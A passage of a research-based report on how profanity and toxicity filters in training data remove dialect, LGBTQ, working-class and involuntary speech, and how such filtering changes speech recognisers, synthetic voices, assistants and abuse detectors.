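In the formula, *p* is 0.11 per cent, *a* is 37 per cent and *b* is about 8 per cent, so the share falls to 0.08 per cent. This is a drop of about a third, but less than 0.04 percentage points.

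The 37 per cent figure is uncertain because the software often mislabelled documents. Native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of African American English in 45 per cent of the texts to which the software gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The loss of real African American English was smaller than 37 per cent if the block list mostly removed such lists, and larger if it mostly kept them.

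A separate check by Deas and colleagues suggests that filtering did remove real dialect. They used a program that detects 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 became less frequent after filtering, and the order of the most common ones changed. Leaving out "is" or "are" had been the most frequent feature, but it became far less common. The block list contains no grammar, so pages that leave out these verbs must have been more likely to contain a listed word. They suggest that such filtering may affect speakers differently by region and class.

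Some of the text the list removed was no loss. The native speakers judged stereotyped or inappropriate texts to be more common before filtering than after, though they seldom agreed on which texts these were. Hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk at home, also became a little less common. About 15 per cent of the unfiltered documents shared a run of eight words or word pieces with such lyrics, compared with 12 per cent of the filtered ones.

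The native speakers thought that 51 per cent of the texts with features of the dialect that remained after filtering were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-written, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

All of this evidence comes from web pages, so the 37 per cent figure can't be applied to recordings. The closest equivalent in speech would be deleting a whole conversation, rather than a five-second clip, because of one word.

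### Tests of 16 automated filters

Many developers now filter text with trained models instead of block lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on RedPajama-v2, a pool of web text. Based on the scores the filters assigned, 13 were more likely to remove texts classed as African American English than texts classed as mainstream white English.

Some of these filters check which language a text is in, and others rate its quality, rather than looking for objectionable content. So a developer who never searches for swearing could still lose more African American English than mainstream English by removing transcripts that a model scores as badly written.

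This test depends on the same unreliable software. Deas and colleagues used texts that the software had given at least a 0.8 probability of being in the dialect. In that range, the native speakers had found features of the dialect in less than a third of the C4 texts. The filters may therefore have been reacting partly to lists of rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove.

The test also compared average scores, and a lower average doesn't show how many texts a developer would delete. *How AI Fails* (2025) examined a toxicity model that gave posts in African American English higher scores than posts in standard English. Their median score was only about 0.05, far below any likely threshold, so a filter would have kept most of them. But at nearly every threshold, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless posts in African American English than in standard English.

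In a second test, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on three kinds of African American English: hip-hop lyrics, tweets, and transcripts of recorded interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). The results were more encouraging for people who work with speech, as 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the interviews than the lyrics or tweets. Deas and colleagues point out that such transcripts are scarce online, so a developer's choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

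This test shows that most filters treat Black people's conversation better than rap lyrics. But it included no transcripts of white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat Black people's conversation as well as white people's.

### Toxicity scores for recorded interviews

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, which is the closest to a direct measurement on speech. They used transcripts of 142 interviews from CORAAL and 39 from Buckeye, a collection of interviews with white speakers from central Ohio. They counted the expressions in each sentence that appear in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of African American English with more than 1,800 entries, then scored the sentences with two versions of Detoxify and with Perspective, Google's toxicity detector.

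All three detectors gave higher scores to sentences with more of these expressions, even after the researchers allowed for grammar, swearing and other features of the wording. Leaving out sentences with swear words did not significantly change the results, so profanity can't fully explain the higher scores.

The researchers also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores from these detectors and three tools that measure positive or negative feeling. They found 243 in the interviews. The sentence with the worse score contained more of the dictionary's expressions in 77 per cent of the pairs and fewer in 12 per cent. The comparison used simple counts, so some of the difference could be due to longer sentences having room for more expressions.

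However, the speaker's race had no significant effect on the scores. The white speakers from Ohio used the dictionary's expressions as often as the Black speakers did, at just under one per sentence. At that rate, many of the expressions must also be everyday words or widespread slang. The detectors seem to penalise certain phrases no matter who says them. On this evidence, a toxicity filter would remove some harmless casual talk from both collections, but it wouldn't clearly remove more from the Black speakers.

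Resende and colleagues found a weaker bias in the CORAAL interviews than in tweets. Spelling may be one reason. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24, while one version of Detoxify scored them 0.03 and 0.76. CORAAL's transcribers mostly use standard spelling, and speech recognisers usually do too, so a cascade that transcribes speech before scoring it may avoid the spelling problem. It would still be subject to bias against the words themselves. For example, the "unbiased" version of Detoxify scored "You're white" at 0.25 and "You're black" at 0.89.

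Interviews may also understate the problem, because people don't always talk to an interviewer as they would to a friend. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that CORAAL's speakers may have shifted towards more standard English with interviewers who were strangers or not African American. It therefore used only the 48 interviews, out of more than 220, in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. Scoring those 48 separately would better test how filtering affects casual speech.

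### How collections of African American English handle profanity

The makers of CORAAL wanted to preserve how people talk, and they seem to have left the swearing in. CORAAL has 222 main speakers and about 159.5 hours of speech, according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). Kendall and Farrington explain in the *CORAAL User Guide* (2018) that the editors cover names, addresses, workplaces and schools with a tone. The editors have no similar code for profanity, and their spelling rules include "bih", a shortened form of "bitch". A word list that matches only whole words would miss "bih" unless somebody added it.

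The editors occasionally cut a passage because of its content. They removed more than two minutes from one interview because it contained "a graphic personal story", although the speaker had allowed them to publish it. They recorded the cut in the file that describes the interviews, and researchers can ask for many of the missing passages. This is a good model for other datasets because users can see what was removed and why.

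The interviewers asked about games, school, favourite films, work and the neighbourhood. These questions, like those used for Common Voice's spontaneous speech, gave people little reason to swear.

A newer collection comes from Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership between Google and Howard University, a historically Black university. More than 530 African Americans in 32 states received up to $599 each for three weeks of answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?", according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). A Black-owned company transcribed the 600 hours of answers.

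The researchers recruited people at community events and encouraged natural speech. In an interview carried by LAist, Gloria Washington, one of the project's leaders, described an event where people talked about slang from Washington, D.C. Neither Washingtonian nor Howard University's announcement mentions a rule on profanity, though the dataset's documentation may contain one.

Howard's researchers also found little natural African American English in existing speech data, because many Black users have learned to change how they talk so that voice software will understand them. This speech is lost before any filtering, so a filter's removal rate would understate the total loss.

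These two collections can't make up for heavy filtering elsewhere. Together they have about 760 hours of speech, roughly 0.1 per cent of what OpenAI used to train Whisper. Access is also limited. CORAAL's licence covers only non-commercial use, so companies need separate permission. Howard owns its dataset and first offered it only to historically Black colleges and universities, although Google can use it to improve its own products. Most developers who delete casual African American English from scraped recordings will have no easy way to replace it.

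### Reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ speakers

If a block list contains a slur, it removes every use of the word that the transcript gets right, including friendly, reclaimed uses as well as hostile ones.

A trained classifier could in principle do better, but Resende and colleagues give an example in which two do badly. Perspective scored "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" at 0.24. The same sentence with a form of the n-word in place of "friends" and with dialect spellings scored 0.79. One version of Detoxify went from 0.001 to 0.61. Both versions of the sentence are affectionate, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the second, while a threshold of 0.8 would keep it. Because the spelling changed along with the word, the example doesn't show how much the slur alone raised the scores.

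Filters can remove LGBTQ people's speech when it includes reclaimed slurs, describes abuse they have received, or mentions sex. The C4 rule would have discarded a page of advice on safe sex and an account of being called a slur at school. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attempts to block pornography also reduced the amount of LGBTQ text and African American English. Resende and colleagues cite a study in which toxicity models consistently scored drag queens' language as more toxic. Both findings come from written text, but they probably matter for transcripts of speech too.

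Developers often can't measure the loss in speech datasets. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, audited six English collections and found that openly transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people made up between 0 and 1.4 per cent of the speakers. The version of Common Voice they examined had 94,911 speakers, none of whom had chosen the label "transgender" or "non-binary". Some transgender and non-binary people had probably contributed without saying so, since being open could expose them to harassment.

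When no speakers are labelled, *p* is zero and the formula is useless. A filter could remove every recording by a transgender speaker from Common Voice without changing any of its gender statistics. The audit also doesn't cover gay, lesbian and bisexual speakers, because the datasets recorded gender but not sexual orientation.

One of the six collections, Fair-Speech, lost speakers for a different reason. Meta built it to test whether recognisers work equally well for everyone, but left out the small number of recordings from non-binary people "to not show skewed results". It is reasonable not to publish an error rate based on a handful of recordings, but Meta could still have kept the recordings in the dataset. Sheppard and colleagues measured who was present in the datasets and did not test profanity filters, so their results can't show how much LGBTQ speech such filters remove.

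### Class and region

Love's counts of swearing in British conversation give a rough idea of what a filter might do to working-class speech. In the 1990s recordings, working-class speakers used 41 swear words per ten thousand words and middle-class speakers 8. Suppose each class supplied half of a collection, people spoke at 144 words a minute, and the swear words fell at random. A developer who deleted every recording with a swear word would get these results:

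| Length of each recording | Working-class speech removed | Middle-class speech removed | Working-class share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5% | 1% | 49% |
| 1 minute | 45% | 11% | 38% |
| 10 minutes | 99.7% | 68% | 1% |

The speakers and their swearing are the same in every row, but the working-class share falls from 49 per cent to 1 per cent as the recordings get longer. Real losses would be smaller, especially in long recordings, because swear words come in bursts and a few speakers may account for much of the swearing.

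The class gap in swearing may also have closed, so a filter that would have discriminated by class thirty years ago may not do so today. In the 2010s recordings, the two classes swore at about the same rate. The same filter would remove about as much speech from one as from the other, and more from students than from either.

The same question is hard to study in African American English because few recordings have the necessary labels. CORAAL has eight parts from different places and periods, and only three list the speakers' social class.

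Regional speech can also pass through a filter more easily than standard speech. Ortega, Ahmad and Chen (2024), in *Nollywood*, checked the transcripts of one Nigerian film and one American film against the ETOX word list. The list flagged 2.1 per cent of the Nigerian film, 3.4 per cent of the American one, and less than 1 per cent of a collection of spoken and written Nigerian English.

Two films can't represent two countries, and this pair may differ in plot as much as in dialect. The Nigerian film could also contain insults that the list doesn't include. Still, the result is a reminder that a filter can miss a region's abusive language as well as delete its harmless slang, such as the Scottish use of "cunt" for a friend.

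### Involuntary swearing

A minority of people with Tourette syndrome have coprolalia, which makes them say obscene or offensive words involuntarily. These words may be slurs, and they may be unrelated to what the person is talking about or feeling.

If someone involuntarily swore once a minute on average, at random moments, deleting every five-second clip with a swear word would remove about 8 per cent of their speech. Deleting every ten-minute recording with a swear word would remove practically all of it. If the developer excluded every speaker with a flagged clip, and this speaker had 26 five-second clips, they would have an 89 per cent chance of being removed from the dataset.

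A project can exclude people with vocal tics even without a profanity filter. Common Voice's rule against added words would exclude a clip in which a tic added a word, whether that word was "fuck" or "hello".

A stranger listening to a short clip may be unable to tell that the speaker's swearing was involuntary. The speaker could explain if the project asked, and the project could tag the profanity as not aimed at anyone without publishing the speaker's diagnosis.

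## How filtered data changes the models trained on it

Some voice models may need speech that others can do without. A speech recogniser has to learn swear words to transcribe them. A synthetic voice or spoken assistant may repeat abuse from its training data, so its developer has more reason to remove it. An abuse detector can't learn to recognise abuse without examples.

The most direct way to measure how filtering changes a model would be to train the same model twice, once on a full collection of recordings and once on the same collection with the objectionable speech removed. No published study seems to have done this with a voice model. The available evidence consists of speech recognisers' errors, a few developers' accounts, and experiments on text.

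### How a recogniser chooses a word

A traditional speech recogniser has two parts. An acoustic model estimates how well each possible word fits the sound, and a language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is in the first place. The recogniser looks for the words W with the highest value of:

P(sound | W) × P(W)

Suppose somebody says "what the fuck", and the acoustic model scores "fuck" ten times higher than "duck" based on the sound. If a developer has removed nearly all swearing from the training text, the language model might give "duck" a hundred times the probability of "fuck" after "what the". The recogniser combines the two scores, so it would write "duck". Newer recognisers such as Whisper use a single network to match sounds and predict words, but they still learn from their transcripts which words tend to follow one another.

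Too much swearing in the training text causes the opposite mistake. *What AI tells us about swearing at work* (2021), from the business phone company Dialpad, describes an important customer's complaint that its call transcripts were full of swear words. Much of the swearing was real, but the system also often transcribed a shushing noise as "shit" and the word "fact" as some form of "fuck".

Dialpad's staff traced the false swear words to the language model. One of its training datasets was supposed to contain meeting transcripts but actually contained voice chats between gamers, who swore far more than Dialpad's customers. Dialpad says removing that dataset "went a long way" towards fixing the problem, but gives no figures.

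Dialpad's account is the closest thing to a developer's before-and-after comparison of screening a recogniser's training data, and the screening helped. But Dialpad removed the gamers' chats because they matched business calls poorly, and it continued to train on ordinary conversations that include swearing. It counted about one swear word per hour across its calls, compared with roughly 11 per hour of continuous talk in Love's recent British recordings. A recogniser for business calls should therefore encounter less profanity than one for conversations between friends, though both need to recognise the words.

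Deepgram, another transcription company, does not clean its training data in ways that would stop a model from predicting certain words, according to a representative in *Profanity filter for Nova*, a discussion on its support forum. Customers who want to hide profanity can ask for a list of 1,200 terms and censor the transcripts themselves, so the same recogniser can serve both a court reporter and a children's broadcaster.

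### Errors on abusive words

Speech recognisers seem to have trouble with some abusive words. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, An, Lee and colleagues (2024) had ten people read 300 sentences from HateXplain, a collection of online posts, and transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v2. The word error rate was 17.5 per cent overall and 30.3 per cent for words that annotators had marked as evidence of hate speech. In one recording, Whisper transcribed an ethnic slur as "cake". The gap was similar when a synthetic voice read the sentences, with error rates of 8.5 per cent overall and 18.3 per cent for the marked words.

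Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, found that the large version of Whisper transcribed hateful speech almost as accurately as safe speech. They had a language model turn 100 short, harmless conversations into 24,000 unsafe versions by rewriting one turn in each, and a synthetic voice read out the new turn. The large version got 1.46 per cent of words wrong in safe turns and 1.53 per cent in hateful ones. The gap was somewhat wider for the smaller Whisper Base, which got 3.02 per cent wrong in safe turns and 4.06 per cent in hateful ones.

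The two results are compatible because An and colleagues measured errors on the hateful words themselves, whereas Ivry and Watanabe averaged errors over every word in the turn. If one word in 20 is a slur and the recogniser misses 30 per cent of slurs, the average error rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points. Even a rise that small would have been visible in Ivry and Watanabe's figures, so their hateful turns probably contained few slurs. Language models tend to write hate speech in tidy sentences, and the mildest turns were meant to be barely noticeable.

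Neither study shows that filtering causes the errors. Slurs are rare in most recordings anyway, and recognisers make more mistakes on rare words of every kind.

Two other studies gave a recogniser extra examples of objectionable speech instead of filtering them out. Oshima and colleagues, who built the recogniser that masks hate speech, also tested a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a second stage masks hateful words. After Whisper was trained further on 1,683 hateful sentences, the cascade masked 54.4 per cent of the words it should have, up from 36.7 per cent, and its overall word error rate fell from 32.6 to 25.8 per cent. Before this extra training, Whisper had written "knitter" for an anti-Black slur, so the second stage had nothing to mask.

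The same synthetic voice read the training and test sentences, which weakens the evidence that recognisers need examples of abuse. Whisper may simply have adapted to the voice. The researchers' measure of errors outside the masks also fell, from 57.1 to 47.4 per cent, which suggests that at least part of the gain was unrelated to hateful words. Training another copy on harmless sentences in the same voice would have separated the two effects.

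In *FSP Finder*, Able, Clark and colleagues trained Whisper further on song lines that a text classifier had flagged as explicit, to help radio stations censor music. They had about 2,000 lines, including the test set. The word error rate fell from 64 to 53 per cent, but they didn't count errors on swear words separately, and the model may mainly have learned to transcribe singing. They say it became very sensitive to explicit content, which suits a censoring tool but could add swear words nobody said to transcripts of ordinary speech.

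Both experiments at least suggest that a developer can improve a finished recogniser with an hour or a few hours of suitable recordings. If so, developers may be able to fairly easily restore a recogniser's ability to recognise common swear words after filtering has damaged it, provided that somebody has kept the recordings. Slang and reclaimed slurs would be harder to restore, because there are more of them and fewer people use each one.

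### Recognition of African American English

Speech recognisers have long made more mistakes with Black speakers than with white speakers. In a 2020 study, Koenecke and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the services got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers.

Those services have changed a great deal since, but more recent models have the same problem. Speech Technology's *Minorities More Vulnerable to Speech Recognition Inaccuracy* describes a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Stanford that tested wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. All three models transcribed standard American English significantly better than African American English, and they also did worse on Chicano English and on Spanglish, a mixture of Spanish and English.

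Neither study attributes the gap to content filtering. Many other causes are possible, including pronunciation and grammar that are rare in the recogniser's training data. A word list that removes casual African American English from that data could plausibly widen the gap, but nobody has measured the effect.

Researchers could measure the effect of filtering by training three versions of one recogniser: one on all the recordings, one on those that pass a profanity filter, and one on what remains after removing the same number of hours at random. If the filtered version did worse on African American English than the randomly reduced one, the cause would be the kind of speech removed and not just the amount. They would also need to test on casual speech, since a recogniser could do well on careful interviews and still fail on a conversation between friends.

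### What a synthetic voice learns

A text-to-speech model reads out the text a user gives it, so removing abuse from its training recordings does little to stop someone from making it say a slur. A model trained on words like "duck" and "fun" can probably pronounce "fuck" too. A filter on the input text would be a more direct safeguard.

Removing recordings could do more harm to how the voice sounds. If the filter mostly removes angry, excited or intimate speech, the model has fewer examples of those tones to learn from. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on how much a developer can safely discard. It describes synthetic voices trained on a large pool of recordings, with and without filters for sound quality. The filters checked how well Whisper's transcript matched the existing one, how clean the audio sounded, and how much of each clip was speech.

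The researchers trained every version for the same number of steps, so that a larger collection didn't also mean longer training. Combining the checks and cutting the worst 15 per cent gave the best average results. Cutting 15 per cent generally worked better than cutting 50 per cent, which the researchers attributed to a loss of variety under the harsher filter.

A profanity filter would remove different clips, since the recording with the clearest audio may also contain the most swearing. But the experiment shows that a voice can get worse when its developer discards too much speech, even if each discarded clip scores poorly on a quality measure. The transcript check could also drop more recordings in dialects that Whisper transcribes inaccurately.

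### What a spoken assistant might repeat

A spoken assistant chooses its own words, unlike a text-to-speech model, so abuse in its training data is a more serious risk. But there is little direct evidence on how filtering changes what assistants say. According to *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the field, developers usually test for toxicity by prompting the assistant, transcribing its spoken replies and scoring the text. Meta tested SpiRit-LM this way, as did OpenAI with GPT-4o's voice mode.

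Such a test would miss an assistant that says "well done" in a contemptuous voice. The survey notes that few studies have examined toxic delivery, such as cruel sarcasm. A developer who removes hostile-sounding recordings therefore has no established way to check whether the assistant now sounds kinder or just less expressive.

Speech translation is a better documented case. *SeamlessM4T* measures added toxicity, meaning toxic words in a translation that have no counterpart in the original. Added toxicity averaged 0.15 per cent in one test set and was 63 per cent lower than with Whisper large-v2 in the languages both models cover. Meta's researchers write that filtering the training data "may have contributed".

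The filter probably explains only part of the difference, because the two models also had different designs and training data. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that stricter filters reduced toxicity more in written translations, so a stricter speech filter might also have a larger effect.

Sometimes the speaker wants the filter. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes a man who uses a communication aid and trained a language model to suggest messages in his style. Before training, he removed profanity and dark humour from his past messages because he wanted to use them at his own discretion and didn't want the AI to be responsible for saying such things on his behalf. A stranger filtering his messages with a word list might have produced a similar dataset, but would have taken that decision away from him.

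### Why abuse detectors need abuse

Removing abusive speech from shared datasets leaves less data for training abuse detectors. An and colleagues trained their audio classifier on 14,183 clips of synthetic speech because recordings of people speaking hatefully are scarce and hard to collect. The classifier was correct about 71 per cent of the time on both synthetic speech and speech from ten human readers.

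Synthetic abuse can partly replace real abuse in training data. But the human readers in the study read online posts aloud in quiet rooms, which is much closer to the training data than a real argument is. A detector trained this way has no examples of people interrupting one another, shouting across a street or insulting someone while laughing. The best cascade in the study was right 77 per cent of the time, so there was room for the audio classifier to improve.

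### Early experiments on filtered text

Longpre and colleagues (2023) compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. They found that filtering out toxic text made the models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work.

Xu and colleagues' *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that methods for making a trained model less toxic also made it less useful on African American English and on text that mentions minority groups. Later studies found a similar bias in data filters, though Xu and colleagues were changing the behaviour of existing models instead of choosing what to train them on. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) still cites the 2021 paper in its audit of filters and guardrails.

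Both papers leave developers to choose between a model trained on everything, which may produce abuse, and one trained on filtered text, which may understand less. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by considering training and later corrections together.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Their starting point was that a model has to store more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap. They defined the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

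E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| among all other concepts *j*

Here v(i) is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction in which the model stores concept *i*. An entanglement of 0 means a developer can adjust the concept without disturbing any other, and 1 means two concepts lie along the same line.

In a small test, the researchers trained tiny models to store 12 sequences in four dimensions and varied how often some of the sequences appeared. The rare sequences were the most entangled. As they added more examples of these sequences, the entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it may store it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, and a developer who suppresses it will damage those ideas too.

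Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive talk. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

Raising the share of 4chan text in the training data made the models steadily better at detecting toxicity, up to a share of 25 per cent. It also made the text they generated more toxic, at least up to 20 per cent. Their general knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text, 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent, and 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so these small models had little general knowledge to lose.

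The researchers next tried to make the models less toxic. In one method, they gave the models a written instruction to be respectful. In another, called steering, they found the parts of the model whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text and shifted that activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. The table gives the average toxicity of replies to prompts about 13 demographic groups, which Google's Perspective scored from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

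| Treatment after training | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict text. Strong steering almost eliminated its toxicity but made it considerably worse at predicting text. A loss of 2.60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words or word pieces, and a loss of 3.23 means it is choosing among about 25.

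Steering worked best with a 10 per cent share of 4chan text. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The benefit also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the models on people's preferences between replies, a 10 per cent share of 4chan text lowered the final toxicity score from 38.9 to 27.5. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, the score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

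The results give good reason not to assume that cleaner data always produce a safer model, but they don't show that developers should add a 10 per cent share of abusive text to their training data. Li and colleagues say that practitioners should find the right share by experiment. Their models were also very small by current standards, trained on 20 to 26 billion words and word pieces, and Perspective, which scored the replies, has biases. Because 4chan is an extreme source, the experiment provides little evidence about whether keeping ordinary swearing has the same effect.

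### Rewriting the text instead

A developer could instead keep the meaning of a toxic sentence and change its wording. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tested this on a collection of hate speech, in four steps:

1. They trained a small language model on the hate speech, so that it learned which words tend to appear there.
2. They asked a second model to rewrite each sentence without the toxicity. As it wrote, software compared the two models' predictions and held back the words that the toxic model favoured most.
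3. The second model produced several versions of each sentence, some more adventurous than others.
4. Software chose the version with the best combination of a low Detoxify score and a meaning close to the original.

The researchers then trained four existing language models further on the rewritten text. They had each model continue each of a set of prompts 25 times and recorded how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. The rate fell from 54 to 18 per cent for GPT2-XL, an older model, and from 59 to 16 per cent for LLaMA2-7B. The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting rate as 42 per cent, which is the rate the two best rival methods achieved.

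Holding back toxic words accounted for most of the effect. When the second model had only the instruction to rewrite, GPT2-XL's figure was still 48 per cent.

The variety of three-word phrases in GPT2-XL's output also fell by half, although the rewritten training text was about as varied as the original. LLaMA2-7B's output became much less fluent by an automatic measure, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 40.9 to 38.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues warn that rewriting can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity. They also note that they relied mainly on automatic measures and that human readers might have noticed more.

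The experiment used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten sentences and to evaluate the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid text that Detoxify scores as toxic. Avoiding such text can mean little, since a sentence about a "stupid essay" gets a low score once "stupid" is removed. The experiment also started with models already trained on large amounts of unfiltered text, so it can't show how a model trained only on rewritten text from the beginning would behave.

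### Which results should carry over to speech

Li et al. and Longpre et al. both found that models detect abuse better when their training data contains more of it. This is the finding most likely to hold for speech, because a detector that has never heard a quiet threat has no obvious way to learn what one sounds like.

The increase in toxic output should carry over to spoken assistants, because many of them contain a language model trained on text. It applies less to speech recognisers, whose output has to match a recording. Dialpad's experience suggests that the equivalent problem for recognisers is transcribing swear words that nobody said, and that developers can reduce these errors by matching the amount of swearing in the training data to the amount in the speech the recogniser will meet.

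It is much less certain that extra toxic data would make a voice model easier to correct. Steering might work on an assistant's wording, but nobody seems to have tested whether it can remove contempt from a voice without also removing warmth. Steering is hardly necessary for a speech recogniser, since developers can mask offensive words in the finished transcript.

The 10 per cent figure shouldn't carry over to voice data, because it came from one small model, one forum and one method of correction. Text classifiers flag roughly 1 to 3 per cent of common audio datasets, and much of that is harmless, so a developer who wanted 10 per cent would have to seek out abusive recordings. Those recordings also contain the voices of real people, including the people being abused.

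Rewriting is the hardest method to transfer to speech data. If a developer changes "I left my fucking keys inside" to "I left my keys inside" in the transcript alone, a recogniser learns to skip a word that is in the audio, just as it does with masked transcripts. To make the audio match, the developer would have to replace it too, probably with a synthetic voice. The new recording would no longer be authentic speech, and it could easily lose the irritation that made the speaker swear.
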